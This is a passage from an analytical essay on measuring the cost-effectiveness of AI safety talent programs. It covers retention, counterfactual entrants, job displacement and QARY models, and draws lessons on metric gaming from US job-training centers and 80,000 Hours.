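| Only people who said so | 1.7% | 92% |
| Giving What We Can's estimate | 5.8% | 74% |
| Everyone who left or went silent | 6.4% | 72% |

Giving What We Can assumed that most members it had not heard from had stopped donating. An AI safety program that counted only confirmed departures would be assuming that every graduate it had not heard from was still in the field.

### Why recent cohorts can't answer the question

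Evaluators cannot yet measure three-year retention for someone who graduated last year. Programs have grown quickly, so recent graduates make up a large share of their alumni. Of the 382 fellows in MATS's publication tracker, 183 (48%) came from cohorts 8 and 9, which had started within about a year of the analysis.

Retention, like placement, needs a separate figure for each cohort, measured at the same number of months after graduation. Otherwise, a growing program can look better at keeping its graduates than one of constant size, even if their graduates leave the field at the same rate. For example, if a program graduates 20, 40, 80 and 160 people in four successive years, all of them enter the field, and 25% of those remaining leave each year, then 188 of the 300 (63%) are still in the field a year after the last group graduates. If the program had graduated 75 people every year, the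 figure would be 51%.

MATS's paid extension makes early retention look even better. It can last a year, so fellows who started in summer 2025 may not have had to find a job until mid-2026. An evaluator should measure retention from the date the funding ends.

Recent cohorts allow a rough estimate of the early rate of leaving. The evaluator divides the number of people who have left by the total years that all participants were observed in the field. If 200 people each spent about six months in the field after their funding ended and 8 then left, the rate is 8 ÷ 100 = 8% a year. But Todd found that people leave mostly in the early years, and guessed that the rate in years five to ten is 50–75% of the rate in the first five. Applying the 8% to a whole career could therefore overstate how many people leave.

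Even a reliable departure rate for all graduates may be wrong for the people whom a program brought into the field. Those who would have entered anyway were probably more committed from the start, like the speakers at the 2014 retreat. Suppose a fellowship places 80 people, 10 of whom would not have entered the field without it. If those 10 leave at 25% a year and the other 70 at 10%, the 10 contribute about 31 researcher-years over five years. Applying the 10% rate to them would give 41.

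A program can also affect whether people stay, and measuring that requires following a comparison group for many years. Economists did this for 3,075 doctors who applied to a research training program at the US National Institutes of Health between 1965 and 1975. The doctors who attended were twice as likely to take a research-focused job afterward as similar applicants who passed the first screening but did not attend, and they were considerably less likely to switch to purely clinical work later. The oldest AI safety fellowships are only about five years old, too young for a study of whole careers.

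## What does one additional researcher cost?

BlueDot Impact spent about £440 on each student in its 2022 course. The cost per additional researcher is much less certain, and could be under £4,000 or over £15,000 depending on how many graduates would have entered the field without the course. The range is wider for selective fellowships, which spend far more per person and choose people who already have good prospects. These estimates also depend on whether graduates take jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty, and on how long they keep doing useful work.

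### Dividing the same budget by fewer people

Suppose a program spends C on N participants. Let q be the share of participants who enter the field only because of the program, d the share of those entrants whose jobs an equally good candidate would have taken, and L the average number of years an entrant works in the field. Then

cost per researcher-year = C ÷ [N × q × (1 − d) × L].

The 2022 course cost about £150,000 (342 × £440). The table divides that total by the number of people in smaller and smaller groups. The last two rows use assumed values for d and L, because BlueDot Impact hasn't published either.

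| What the money bought | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| A place on the course | 342 | £440 |
| A graduate in the field in 2024 | 123 | £1,220 |
| A graduate who had entered since 2022 | 105 | £1,430 |
| An additional entrant, by BlueDot Impact's count | 20 | £7,520 |
| An additional entrant, if the true number is half that | 10 | £15,050 |
| An additional entrant, if the true number is double | 40 | £3,760 |
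| A net addition, if 5 of the 20 displaced someone equally good | 15 | £10,030 |
| A researcher-year, if those 15 leave at 10% a year, counted over five years | 61 | £2,450 |

A fundraiser could truthfully quote £1,220, but that figure counts 18 people who already worked in the field before the course began. The halved and doubled counts of additional researchers are both plausible. BlueDot Impact's wording allows for as few as 11. The count would reach 40 if, without the course, about a quarter of the 85 students who already wanted an AI safety career would still have been outside the field in 2024.

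The table leaves out any time the course saved people who would have entered the field anyway. If the course brought each of those 85 people in six months sooner, it added about 42 researcher-years, about half of what the 20 additional entrants would contribute over five years at 10% attrition. An estimate from BlueDot Impact of the time saved could therefore change the cost considerably.

The £440 figure also leaves out what others spent. Donors paid far more than that for a graduate who went on to a fellowship, and the fellowship may have been just as necessary. People often take both a cheap introductory course and an expensive fellowship on their way into the field, so comparing the costs as if either could replace the other is misleading.

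### A bootcamp and a fellowship

ML4Good's bootcamps cost about €30,000 each for roughly 20 people, or €1,500 a place. Carolina Oliveira, then one of its two full-time staff, gave these figures in an interview with Gergő Gaspar. The cheapest bootcamp had cost about €22,000, and the most expensive, for 26 people, about €40,000. Teachers and assistants were the largest expense, followed by the venue.

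If six of the 20 participants later found jobs in the field, each placement would cost €5,000. If two of the six would not have entered the field otherwise, each additional entrant would cost €15,000. If only one would not have, the cost would be €30,000. Because a difference of one person can double the cost, a single bootcamp can't give a reliable figure. Pooling the 12 bootcamps ML4Good was running each year at the time would give a more reliable one.

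The €30,000 may not include the two permanent staff. If each cost €60,000 a year, they would add €10,000 to every bootcamp and raise the cost of each outcome by a third. Interviewers cared more about applicants' motivation and plans than about their technical background, so some participants would probably have entered the field anyway.

By Kidd's figure, an extra MATS fellow costs $40,800. Adding six months of extension stipend for 80% of fellows raises this to about $77,700. At an 80% placement rate, the cost per placement is $51,000 without the extension stipend and $97,000 with it. The next table shows the cost per additional entrant for three possible effects of the program on a fellow's chance of working in the field.

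| Increase in the chance of entering | Additional entrants per 100 fellows | Cost of each, without the extension | Cost of each, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 | $408,000 | $777,000 |
| 20 points | 20 | $204,000 | $388,000 |
| 40 points | 40 | $102,000 | $194,000 |

Nobody knows which row is right, because MATS has no comparison group. Even the cost in the middle row is many times BlueDot Impact's £7,520, but MATS fellows do research while they train. A hundred fellows would do about 19 years of work during the ten-week program and another 40 during the extension. Dividing the $7.8 million cost by those 59 years gives about $131,000 per year of research. If most fellows would otherwise have spent that time outside safety research, MATS might be worth its cost for the supervised junior research, even if it changed few careers.

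Kidd's figure is also a marginal cost, the cost of one more fellow when the staff and office already exist. A funder deciding whether to keep the whole program open needs the average cost. MATS reported about $20.9 million in donations for 2025, and its publication tracker lists 169 fellows from the two cohorts that started that year, or about $124,000 per fellow. This is only a rough check, because some of the money may have been for later cohorts, but it suggests the average is well above $40,800.

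### Would someone else have taken the job?

An experiment in France found that help with job-hunting benefited participants partly at the expense of other job seekers. AI safety has no comparable experiment, but rough figures for the number of jobs and graduates suggest that graduates who get junior research jobs often displace other candidates.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from 400 in 2022, or growth of about 40% a year. Another year at that rate would add about 440 posts, roughly one for every five of the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to graduate from research fellowships in 2026. If the field instead has 3,000 people, the top of Erwan's estimate, the same growth would add 1,200 posts, or about one for every two graduates.

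The competition is a little less severe than that, because some people attend two fellowships in a year, others return to a degree, and posts also open when researchers leave. Strong candidates can sometimes persuade a funder to pay for work that no employer had advertised. But people who never attended a fellowship apply for the same jobs, so an additional junior researcher will often take a job that would otherwise have gone to someone nearly as good.

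Employers often report dozens of qualified applicants for a research post but five or fewer for a job running a program or organization. Fellowships for such jobs were expected to produce only about 300 graduates in 2026. If d were 80% for researchers and 20% for organizers, 20 additional entrants would amount to 4 net additions among researchers or 16 among organizers. At the cost of BlueDot Impact's 2022 course, each net addition would cost about £37,600 for researchers and £9,400 for organizers.

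The most direct evidence on individual hires comes from 80,000 Hours, which sends employers lists of promising candidates. By mid-2025 it had found 15 cases that year in which an employer hired someone who had not applied another way and whom the employer had not been considering. It reports 491 searches since 2023 and 24 placements that its searches had some effect on, about one for every 20 searches. A search used to take staff 2 to 5 hours, so each such placement took roughly 40 to 100 hours. Automation has cut the human work to as little as five minutes a search, though staff don't yet know how well the automated lists compare with the old ones.

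80,000 Hours describes the 15 as people in roles that "otherwise likely wouldn't have been filled", while acknowledging that firm counterfactuals are hard to establish in headhunting. Its evidence is weaker than that description. An employer who had not been considering this candidate might still have hired someone else a month later. The person may also have left another AI safety job, in which case a different organization lost a worker. Still, asking whether the employer was already considering the candidate is a much better test than asking whether a graduate found work, and fellowships could apply it to their own placements.

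They would need to ask employers. There is a precedent in the 23 interviews that MATS held in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders about the skills they needed and what limited their hiring. A survey of displacement would have to ask about particular hires. For each one, the employer would estimate v, the value of what it would have had without the graduate, as a share of the graduate's value. If the post would have stayed empty, v is 0, and if the runner-up was just as good, v is 1. Combined with p, the graduate's own estimate of the chance that they would have been in the field anyway, the net addition is about

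(1 − p) × (1 − v).

If a graduate gives a 50% chance that they got their job because of the program, and their employer thinks the runner-up would have been 60% as valuable, the graduate counts as 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of an additional researcher. This is an underestimate if the runner-up finds other work in the field, because the formula treats everything they would have done in this job as lost.

Evaluators should start with a random sample of vacancies instead of a list of successful graduates. If they followed 100 vacancies for six months and found that 60 had an equally good runner-up, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 50% to 70%, which is precise enough to be useful. They could also contact the runners-up, with permission, to see how many found other work in the field. Many employers share a funder with the programs, so the evaluator should be independent of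 the employers, the programs and their funders.

### Three useful years or ten

AI systems already write code, run experiments and help draft papers, so human researchers may not be useful for a whole career. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed that half of those starting in AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability. Shorter careers would greatly raise the cost of each researcher-year.

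The table shows how many researcher-years an entrant contributes on average in the three or ten years after the program ends, if 10% of entrants leave each year.

| When the person starts useful work | Useful work ends after 3 years | Useful work ends after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| One year later | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| Two years later | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Three years later | 0 | 5.2 |

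The shorter period cuts the contribution of someone who starts at once by a little over half, and that of someone who needs two more years of training by more than four-fifths. At £7,520 per additional entrant, before allowing for displacement, a researcher-year from the slower entrant would cost £7,520 over the shorter period, compared with about £1,320 over the longer one. If time is short, a program for first-year students therefore loses far more of its value than one for experienced engineers.

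Better tools could make up for some of the loss. If AI doubled what a researcher achieved in each of the three years, 2.7 years would produce as much as 5.4 years at today's productivity. Other kinds of work may also last longer than research. The commenter who worried about new researchers agreed that the argument applies much less to policy and communications.

### Quality-adjusted research years

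In a simple count, a year of work by a new graduate equals a year by a leading professor. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built models that give such years different weights. It modeled student programs in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* and events for established researchers in *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research*.

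Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant as research on adversarial robustness, which aims to make AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. For each participant, the calculation is

QARYs = s × a × ∫ h(t) r(t) p(t) k(t) v(t) dt, from t = 0 to 60 years.

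Here, s is the value of the person's job relative to a research scientist's, and a is their ability. The functions under the integral are the hours worked, the relevance of the research, productivity, the chance of still being in AI, and the discount for later work. The benefit of a program is the total with the program minus the total without it.

In the simplest example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, who would work from year 2 to year 60, so each contributes an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. The program is therefore expected to produce 11.6 QARYs at about $17,000 each. The full models replace these inputs with estimates from staff and from people who ran programs. In these models, a professor counts as 10 scientists, an engineer or doctoral student counts as 0.1, and research is worth 20% less for each year it is delayed.

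| Program | Cost | QARYs | Cost per QARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high school students, with a scholarship | $9,000,000 | 43 | $209,000 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | $52,000 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | $7,000 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | $2,900 |
| Prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | $2,500 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | $310 |
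| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | $35 |
| Baseline: a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | $6,000 |
| Baseline: a talented doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | $29,000 |

By these figures, a $5,200 party is about 170 times as cost-effective as paying an excellent scientist. The result depends on a very small assumed change in many people's research, and the benefit would be zero without that change. The Center for AI Safety counted as attendees roughly those who stayed for more than five minutes, and assumed that their research would afterward move very slightly toward topics it considers relevant. Because some attendees were professors with long careers ahead of them, the slight change adds up to 150 QARYs.

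Contestants for the prize worked on trojans, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model. The Center for AI Safety considers this topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. It assumed that half of the contestants' research was already on trojans and that the other half had a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. In its model, the average rose to 5.15 after the prize. The Center for AI Safety asked practitioners for their beliefs about such changes, then adjusted the answers for consistency. It warns that this is "not a robust method" for such an important number, and recommends comparing participants' research before and after the program with that of a control group.

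The estimates also changed a lot as the modelers added inputs. The estimate for undergraduate stipends began at 560 QARYs per million dollars. Weighting people by their likely jobs raised it to 2,600, and adjusting for ability and relevance raised it to 18,000. Allowing for productivity, departures and delay then lowered it to 340. Switching between two reasonable views of which research is relevant could change the final result a thousandfold. Other inputs, such as labor costs and job prospects, affected it much less.

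Commenters on the student model were most puzzled by the baselines. One asked how funding a scientist for a single year could produce 84 years of research. The modelers explained that they assumed a scientist ten times as able as average, working on a topic ten times as relevant, which makes 100, and that productivity and delay lower this to 84. For the doctoral student, the rough calculation is

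100 × 0.5 (productivity) × 0.1 (value of a student) × 5 years × 0.5 (delay) = 12.5,

and more exact inputs give a little under 9. Another commenter looked through the published code for the tenfold ability and found every ability setting equal to 1.

The comparison depends on the baseline's assumptions. If the funder could find only scientists of average ability, the year would produce about 8.4 QARYs at $60,000 each. The student group would then look more than eight times as cost-effective as hiring, instead of slightly worse. The baseline also assumes that the scientist would otherwise do research of no relevance to safety, which would be wrong for someone who already works in the field.

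The ranking of student programs is more stable than the absolute figures, except for the student group. Because that group includes doctoral students who will start work soon, it ranks first if later research loses value very quickly and ties for last if such research loses hardly any. A funder's decision to support it would therefore depend on how much time they think is left. Another commenter asked which inputs came from program data and which from staff opinion. Without that distinction, it's hard to treat even the ranking as evidence.

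### The talent multiplier

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argues that field-building can be more valuable than research, even for a good researcher. Someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to enter the field adds the friend's whole career to it, so together they contribute almost twice what one of them would have alone.

The argument requires that the direct work given up is not unusually valuable and that similarly talented people are reasonably easy to persuade. The essay mostly defends the second claim, using the 2023 survey and career stories, which leave out people whom the same efforts did not persuade. For the value of the direct work, it relies on the judgment of its author, a grantmaker. She thinks many recent hires at organizations such as Redwood and the UK AI Security Institute could start or help lead field-building organizations,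 and would do more good there. She acknowledges that she has no rigorous way to compare the value of the two kinds of work.

The talent multiplier is the number of researcher-years a program adds for each one put into it. Suppose a researcher spends a year running a program that brings in three additional people, and 10% of them leave the field each year. Over five years, they contribute 3 × 4.1 = 12.3 researcher-years. If they are half as productive as the organizer and a quarter of them displace someone equally good, the total falls to 4.6. If they also need a year to get started and their useful work ends after three years, it falls to 2.1. If the program brings in one person instead of three, the total is 0.7, and the organizer would have contributed more by staying in research. Counting the money spent on the program would lower all these figures, because that money could also have paid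 for researchers.

Commenters on the essay raised several objections, including one about short timelines. The author replied that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved, so she thinks short timelines count mainly against programs for high school students. Another reply was that most of the impact comes from helping people understand the situation, which doesn't require them to outperform AI at research. The original commenter answered that newcomers who can't contribute to research will still struggle to find mentors and collaborators.

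Some graduates will also help AI companies build more capable systems. A commenter who wrote of "our alumni" at MATS put the ratio of alumni in safety roles to those in capabilities roles at 8 to 1. If one capabilities researcher does as much harm as k safety researchers do good, nine such alumni are worth 8 − k safety researchers. The commenter thought one new safety researcher might offset 100 on capabilities, which puts k at about 0.01. Someone who thinks much safety research also speeds up AI would choose a much larger k and could conclude that the program does harm. One participant argued that if field-building led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, its total effect so far has probably been strongly negative. The author answered that field-building should then also get credit for the wider movement concerned about AI risk, and that she doubts the speedup was large enough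 to outweigh that benefit.

Another objection is that a count of additional researchers leaves out the value of the work entrants give up. Someone with ten years' experience in public health may already be doing a great deal of good. One reply mentioned two doctors with strong public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk, which shows that such moves can succeed but not that they usually do. An evaluator could subtract the value of the old job, though this requires comparing very different kinds of work.

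Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agrees that people do too little field-building but would rather researchers did more of it alongside their research. This is less risky than leaving research entirely. A researcher who spends a tenth of their time on field-building breaks even by adding the equivalent of a tenth of a comparable researcher.

### Social benefit per dollar

Coefficient Giving has estimated the benefit of career programs in a unit that also covers health and income. According to its *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026), its careers fund awarded $13.1 million to 28 organizations and expects each dollar to create about $5,500 of social benefit. The estimate covers about 85% of the recommended grants, weighted by funding, and Coefficient Giving calls it early and uncertain.

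The $5,500 is a measure of benefit, not money that anyone will receive. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* defines the unit, written $CG, as the benefit of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone who earns $500, and a year of healthy life counts as $CG 100,000. The fund normally requires a return of about $CG 2,000 per dollar, which is equivalent to one healthy year for every $50. A return of $CG 5,500 per dollar is equivalent to one healthy year for about $18.

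Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, gives the basic formula:

return = benefits per year × years of benefit × chance of success ÷ cost.

For a career change, the number of years counted depends on how long the person stays in the new job. When Coefficient Giving is one of several funders, staff often take credit only for the share they paid, to avoid counting the same benefit several times. When staff checked about 1,000 of their predictions, things they had thought 40% likely had happened about 35% of the time, so they were slightly optimistic.

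Suppose an advising program spends $200,000, and 20 people change jobs and stay for three years. If each had a 50% chance of not changing jobs without the program, it added an expected 30 years of work. For a return of 5,500, each of those years would have to do as much good as 367 years of healthy life. This may be realistic for a few exceptional jobs, but the estimate depends far more on the value of the job than on the number of people who move. *Going Bigger* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) lists how much to value different kinds of career shift as a question Coefficient Giving's staff have not yet settled.

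The average can also hide weak grants. If half the money earned a return of 10,000 and the other half 1,000, the average would be 5,500, although the second half would not meet the fund's own requirement.

Most of these grants have little to do with AI. Thirteen support careers across many causes, and global health is the most common focus of the other 15, so the $5,500 should not be applied to AI safety programs. Measuring a researcher's value in the same unit would require estimating how much that person reduces the risk of catastrophe. Suppose an additional entrant costs $100,000. To meet the requirement of 2,000, they would have to save the equivalent of 2,000 healthy years. If everyone alive has an average of 30 healthy years left, cutting the chance of human extinction by one in 120 million would be enough. Alumni data can't show whether a typical researcher does ten times as much,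 which would make even an expensive fellowship an excellent use of money, or a tenth as much, which would not justify funding it.

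## Do the metrics change the programs?

Organizers who know that others judge them by jobs, papers and costs may try to improve these figures even when this doesn't make the program better. American job training centers did so for years, and 80,000 Hours lost several months to a badly chosen target. Nobody has shown that an AI safety program changed its work to raise its placement rate, although most programs have some incentive to do so.

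Staff can raise a metric without doing more of the work it is meant to measure, which economists call gaming. Even staff acting in good faith can neglect whatever the metric leaves out. Gaming is hard to see from outside because people hide it. In *A General Test of Gaming*, the economists Courty and Marschke look for it by comparing a metric's correlation with an organization's true goal before and after managers start to reward the metric. If staff game the metric, the correlation should fall. Their evidence from a public organization fits this prediction.

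### Job training centers and the 90-day rule

From 1982 to 2000, the Job Training Partnership Act paid for the training of low-income Americans at more than 600 local centers. Congress wanted the centers to increase people's employment and earnings, but measuring an increase properly requires a comparison group. The trial that had one covered 16 centers, took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. The Department of Labor needed quicker results, so it judged centers mainly by the share of trainees who had a job on the day the center closed their case. A center that beat its standard could add as much as 20 to 30% to its regular budget.

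*Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* (Barnow and Smith, 2004) points out that the Department was wrong to assume that nearly all trainees were unemployed when they enrolled, and that any job afterward would therefore be a gain.

Under an earlier program, centers had hidden failures by keeping some trainees enrolled for two or three years after last contact. The Department therefore made centers close a case once someone had gone 90 days without training. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) reports that centers closed a case at once if the trainee had a job when training ended. Otherwise they waited, and closed it when the trainee found work or on the last permitted day. Employment rates would have been about 20% lower if centers had reported on the day training ended.

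Centers also chose which year to record their failures in. Suppose a center with a standard of 64% has closed 100 cases by the end of the year and has ten unemployed trainees whose cases it can close now or next year.

| Trainees with jobs among the 100 | Rate if the center waits | Rate if it closes the ten cases now | What helps the center most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 45% | Closing them now, since it will miss the standard anyway |
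| 66 | 66% | 60% | Waiting, since closing them would cost it the award |
| 80 | 80% | 73% | Closing them now, since it will meet the standard anyway |

Real centers followed this pattern, which is hard to explain as an effort to help trainees. The centers that gamed the metrics most had the smallest earnings gains per trainee, probably because staff spent time monitoring cases that they could have spent on training. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) concludes that the gaming worked against the organization's true goal. But badly run centers might have both gamed more and trained people less well, so the gaming may not explain the whole difference.

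In 1990 the Department began measuring employment and earnings over the three months after a case closed. When Courty and Marschke later surveyed the centers from the trial, nine of the 11 administrators who answered this part said case managers had started to monitor people until the three months ended. Some centers paid for childcare, transportation or clothing, and case managers pressed employers to keep people on until the third month. No center contacted people again after that. The Department also dropped a measure of cost per job because the measure had discouraged centers from offering longer training.

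Even with honest reporting, the official measures were a poor guide to how much the program helped people. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, used the trial to estimate the program's effect on 43 overlapping groups, such as people of a certain age or at a certain center. They checked whether the groups that did best on the official measures had also gained most over 18 and 30 months. The correlation was essentially zero, and in many cases the groups that looked better had gained less. Measures taken three months after the program usually predicted its effects even less well than measures taken at the end. One reason may be that good training leads some people to study further, which lowers their earnings at first.

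The standards did less harm in admissions than critics had feared. Heckman and colleagues found that cream-skimming, which many critics had expected, made little difference to the program's overall effect, because most kinds of trainee gained by similar amounts. In Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers even favored the most disadvantaged applicants, which would have lowered their center's score. That was only one center, but it shows that staff who care about the people they serve don't always follow the incentive.

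### The plan-change target at 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours set itself the target of tripling its weighted total of plan changes in 2017, as it had in 2016. It also wanted to concentrate on the more valuable changes, those rated 10. These aims conflicted, because a change rated 10 took one to three years to produce. The scale also stopped at 10, so the best changes counted for too little, and the projects planned for the year were better suited to producing changes rated 1.

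Suppose a team can either improve a general career guide, which would lead to 100 changes rated 1 this year, or write specialist articles, which would lead to 20 changes rated 10 in two years. The articles would be worth 200 points and the guide 100, but only the guide would help the team meet this year's target.

80,000 Hours dropped the target halfway through the year and later listed it among its mistakes. It thought staff would have been more effective for several months if they had spent more time on their plans and metrics beforehand. They could have started earlier on specialist content for people who might make the biggest changes, instead of improving the career guide and general-interest articles. Web traffic rose by 80%, but the number of people reporting small changes because of the career guide stayed flat instead of growing as hoped, partly because staff were steering readers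 toward coaching.

80,000 Hours first responded by adding ratings of 100 and 1,000 and resolving to think harder about how easy each kind of change is to produce. The new ratings gave the best changes more weight but did nothing about the delay. In 2019 it replaced the scores after concluding that many donors hadn't found them useful and that they often hadn't helped staff choose between projects. It also regretted focusing on plan changes and skill shortages while paying little attention to its influence on the culture of the effective altruism movement, which might matter more in the long run. The metric only partly explains this neglect, because 80,000 Hours had also believed that other organizations were better placed to guide the movement.

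There is no sign that staff inflated ratings to reach the target. 80,000 Hours attributed the overstatement that Cotra found in its 2018 evaluation mainly to credulity.

Measurement has also improved decisions there. Staff restored the newsletter sign-up to the homepage after finding in their data that people who had joined that way opened emails about as often as other subscribers. More recently, 80,000 Hours cut its spending on paid digital ads and YouTube sponsorships after an internal impact analysis. The summary of its review doesn't include the results of the analysis, but the cuts suggest that the team wanted more than hours of engagement, since ads bring in readers and viewers. The ads may instead have been an expensive way to get those hours.

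### What a placement rate encourages

AI safety programs face less pressure from metrics than job training centers did. No funder seems to use a formula that gives programs more money for higher placement rates. MATS's main funder also does its own detailed evaluations, so an inflated public figure would probably impress applicants and small donors more than it would impress that funder.

Cream-skimming is the easiest way to raise a placement rate. It would matter more in AI safety than it did in job training, because a person can only enter the field once. If someone has a probability y of entering without the program, the program can raise it by at most

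1 − y.

If someone already has a 95% chance of being placed, a program can raise that chance by at most 5 percentage points, whereas earnings have no such ceiling. MATS gives speed as its reason for choosing the strongest applicants, and nobody has shown that it or any other program changed its admissions to improve its figures. An evaluator could check whether the share of newcomers fell after a program began advertising its placement rate.

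Funders could weaken this incentive by adjusting their standards for each program's circumstances, as the Department of Labor did. It set each center's standard according to the local economy and the people the center served, so centers with harder cases had easier standards. A funder could likewise expect a higher placement rate from a fellowship that admits published researchers than from a bootcamp for beginners.

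Fellows who need a job soon after a ten-week program have a reason to choose projects that will quickly produce a paper, and programs that advertise their paper counts have a reason to encourage them. People in the field are aware of this risk. A university organizer commenting on Kairos's announcement praised its team for doing more than "getting more people to output mech interp papers" (papers on the inner workings of AI models). But nobody seems to have tested whether projects became shorter or less risky once programs began counting papers. MATS's extension reduces the pressure to publish quickly by giving fellows more time. A more likely problem is that someone who starts a doctorate after a fellowship lowers the program's six-month placement rate, even if the doctorate makes them a much better researcher.

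Programs could also raise their placement rates by counting any job at an AI lab. MATS's broad category of safety or security and BlueDot Impact's undefined "impactful roles" would allow this, but nobody has shown that either organization counts ordinary product jobs. A separate count of lab jobs outside safety teams would show whether they do.

A placement rate also gives programs a reason to keep people in jobs they should leave. One commenter on the Kairos announcement wanted a robust way to encourage people to quit if they think they are making the situation worse. A program that did this would lose a placement each time someone quit.

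Programs have trained far fewer operators and managers than researchers, even though employers find operators and managers harder to hire. Counts of papers and citations may be a cause, since people who run organizations seldom write papers. Placement rates are an unlikely cause, because graduates should be easier to place where there are few qualified applicants. Placement rates may matter more for older entrants. Someone with a family and 15 years' experience may take longer to find a suitable job than a recent graduate who can move to Berkeley next month, so a program that counts jobs after six months has a reason to prefer the graduate. No program seems to have published outcomes by age or experience, so this remains a guess.

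### Kairos's move toward generalists

Kairos decided in February 2026 to broaden its programs and grow its team. It took over a workshop series and launched the Generator Residency for generalists, then argued publicly in April that generalists were the field's largest gap. Kairos says it made the change because its view of which people the field lacked had changed, it was more confident that it could run ambitious projects, and more funding was available. If it had cared mainly about placement numbers, it might have put all its effort into its established programs, SPAR and Pathfinder.

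This is weak evidence that a program can change course without waiting for its alumni figures. Kairos is also expanding SPAR and Pathfinder, so it didn't have to give anything up. A team that only wanted placements might also have moved toward generalists, because employers find them hard to hire. Kairos probably counted its 80 or so placements after making the decision, since it called the count recent when it announced its new funding later in the year.

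Cost seems to have shaped Kairos's programs more. Kairos began with programs that cost little per additional participant, which let SPAR grow fivefold. It now thinks SPAR should try less hard to limit costs such as computing, and it plans to hire research managers to support newer mentors. The Department of Labor came to a similar view when it dropped its cost measure, although Kairos has not reported that low spending made the training worse.

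Kairos acted on one estimate of outcomes. When it thought that people early in their careers would take years to have an impact, it considered redirecting much of its work. Its newer estimate of 5 to 9 months has encouraged it to expand its support for university groups. But that estimate is for the most promising participants, so it is weak evidence for expanding programs that serve everyone. Success will be harder to judge in the newer programs, where there may be no papers to count. One commenter thought Kairos was probably overestimating how clear the criteria for success were in each new area.

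### Should small programs build instead of measuring?

Some people think small programs should focus on improving and leave evaluation until later. Past experience with performance measurement gives this view some support. Barnow and Smith conclude that the job training standards did little to increase the program's effect on employment and earnings, and 80,000 Hours put significant effort into scores that many of its donors didn't use. Kairos had three staff in January 2026, and a team that small may well do more good by running another workshop than by designing a scoring system.

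However, the trouble in both cases came from a short-term target. A program that skips evaluation and gives its manager a performance target would repeat the mistake. The expensive trial did much more good than the standards because it let economists discover that the standards measured the wrong thing. Small programs that don't study their results will still quote placement rates to applicants and donors. They could limit the work to keeping every application and looking up each cohort once, 18 months later, without setting a target.

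Heckman and colleagues recommend long-term studies to find out which early measures predict lasting effects before anyone rewards programs for meeting them. Funders can pay for such studies more easily than small programs can. Funders should also expect to revise their measures, because staff learn how to influence a measure faster than its designers learn what is wrong with it. The Department of Labor took until 1990 to replace the measures it had introduced in the early 1980s. Programs that run two or three cohorts a year could find and fix a bad measure much sooner if someone checks it against what graduates later do.
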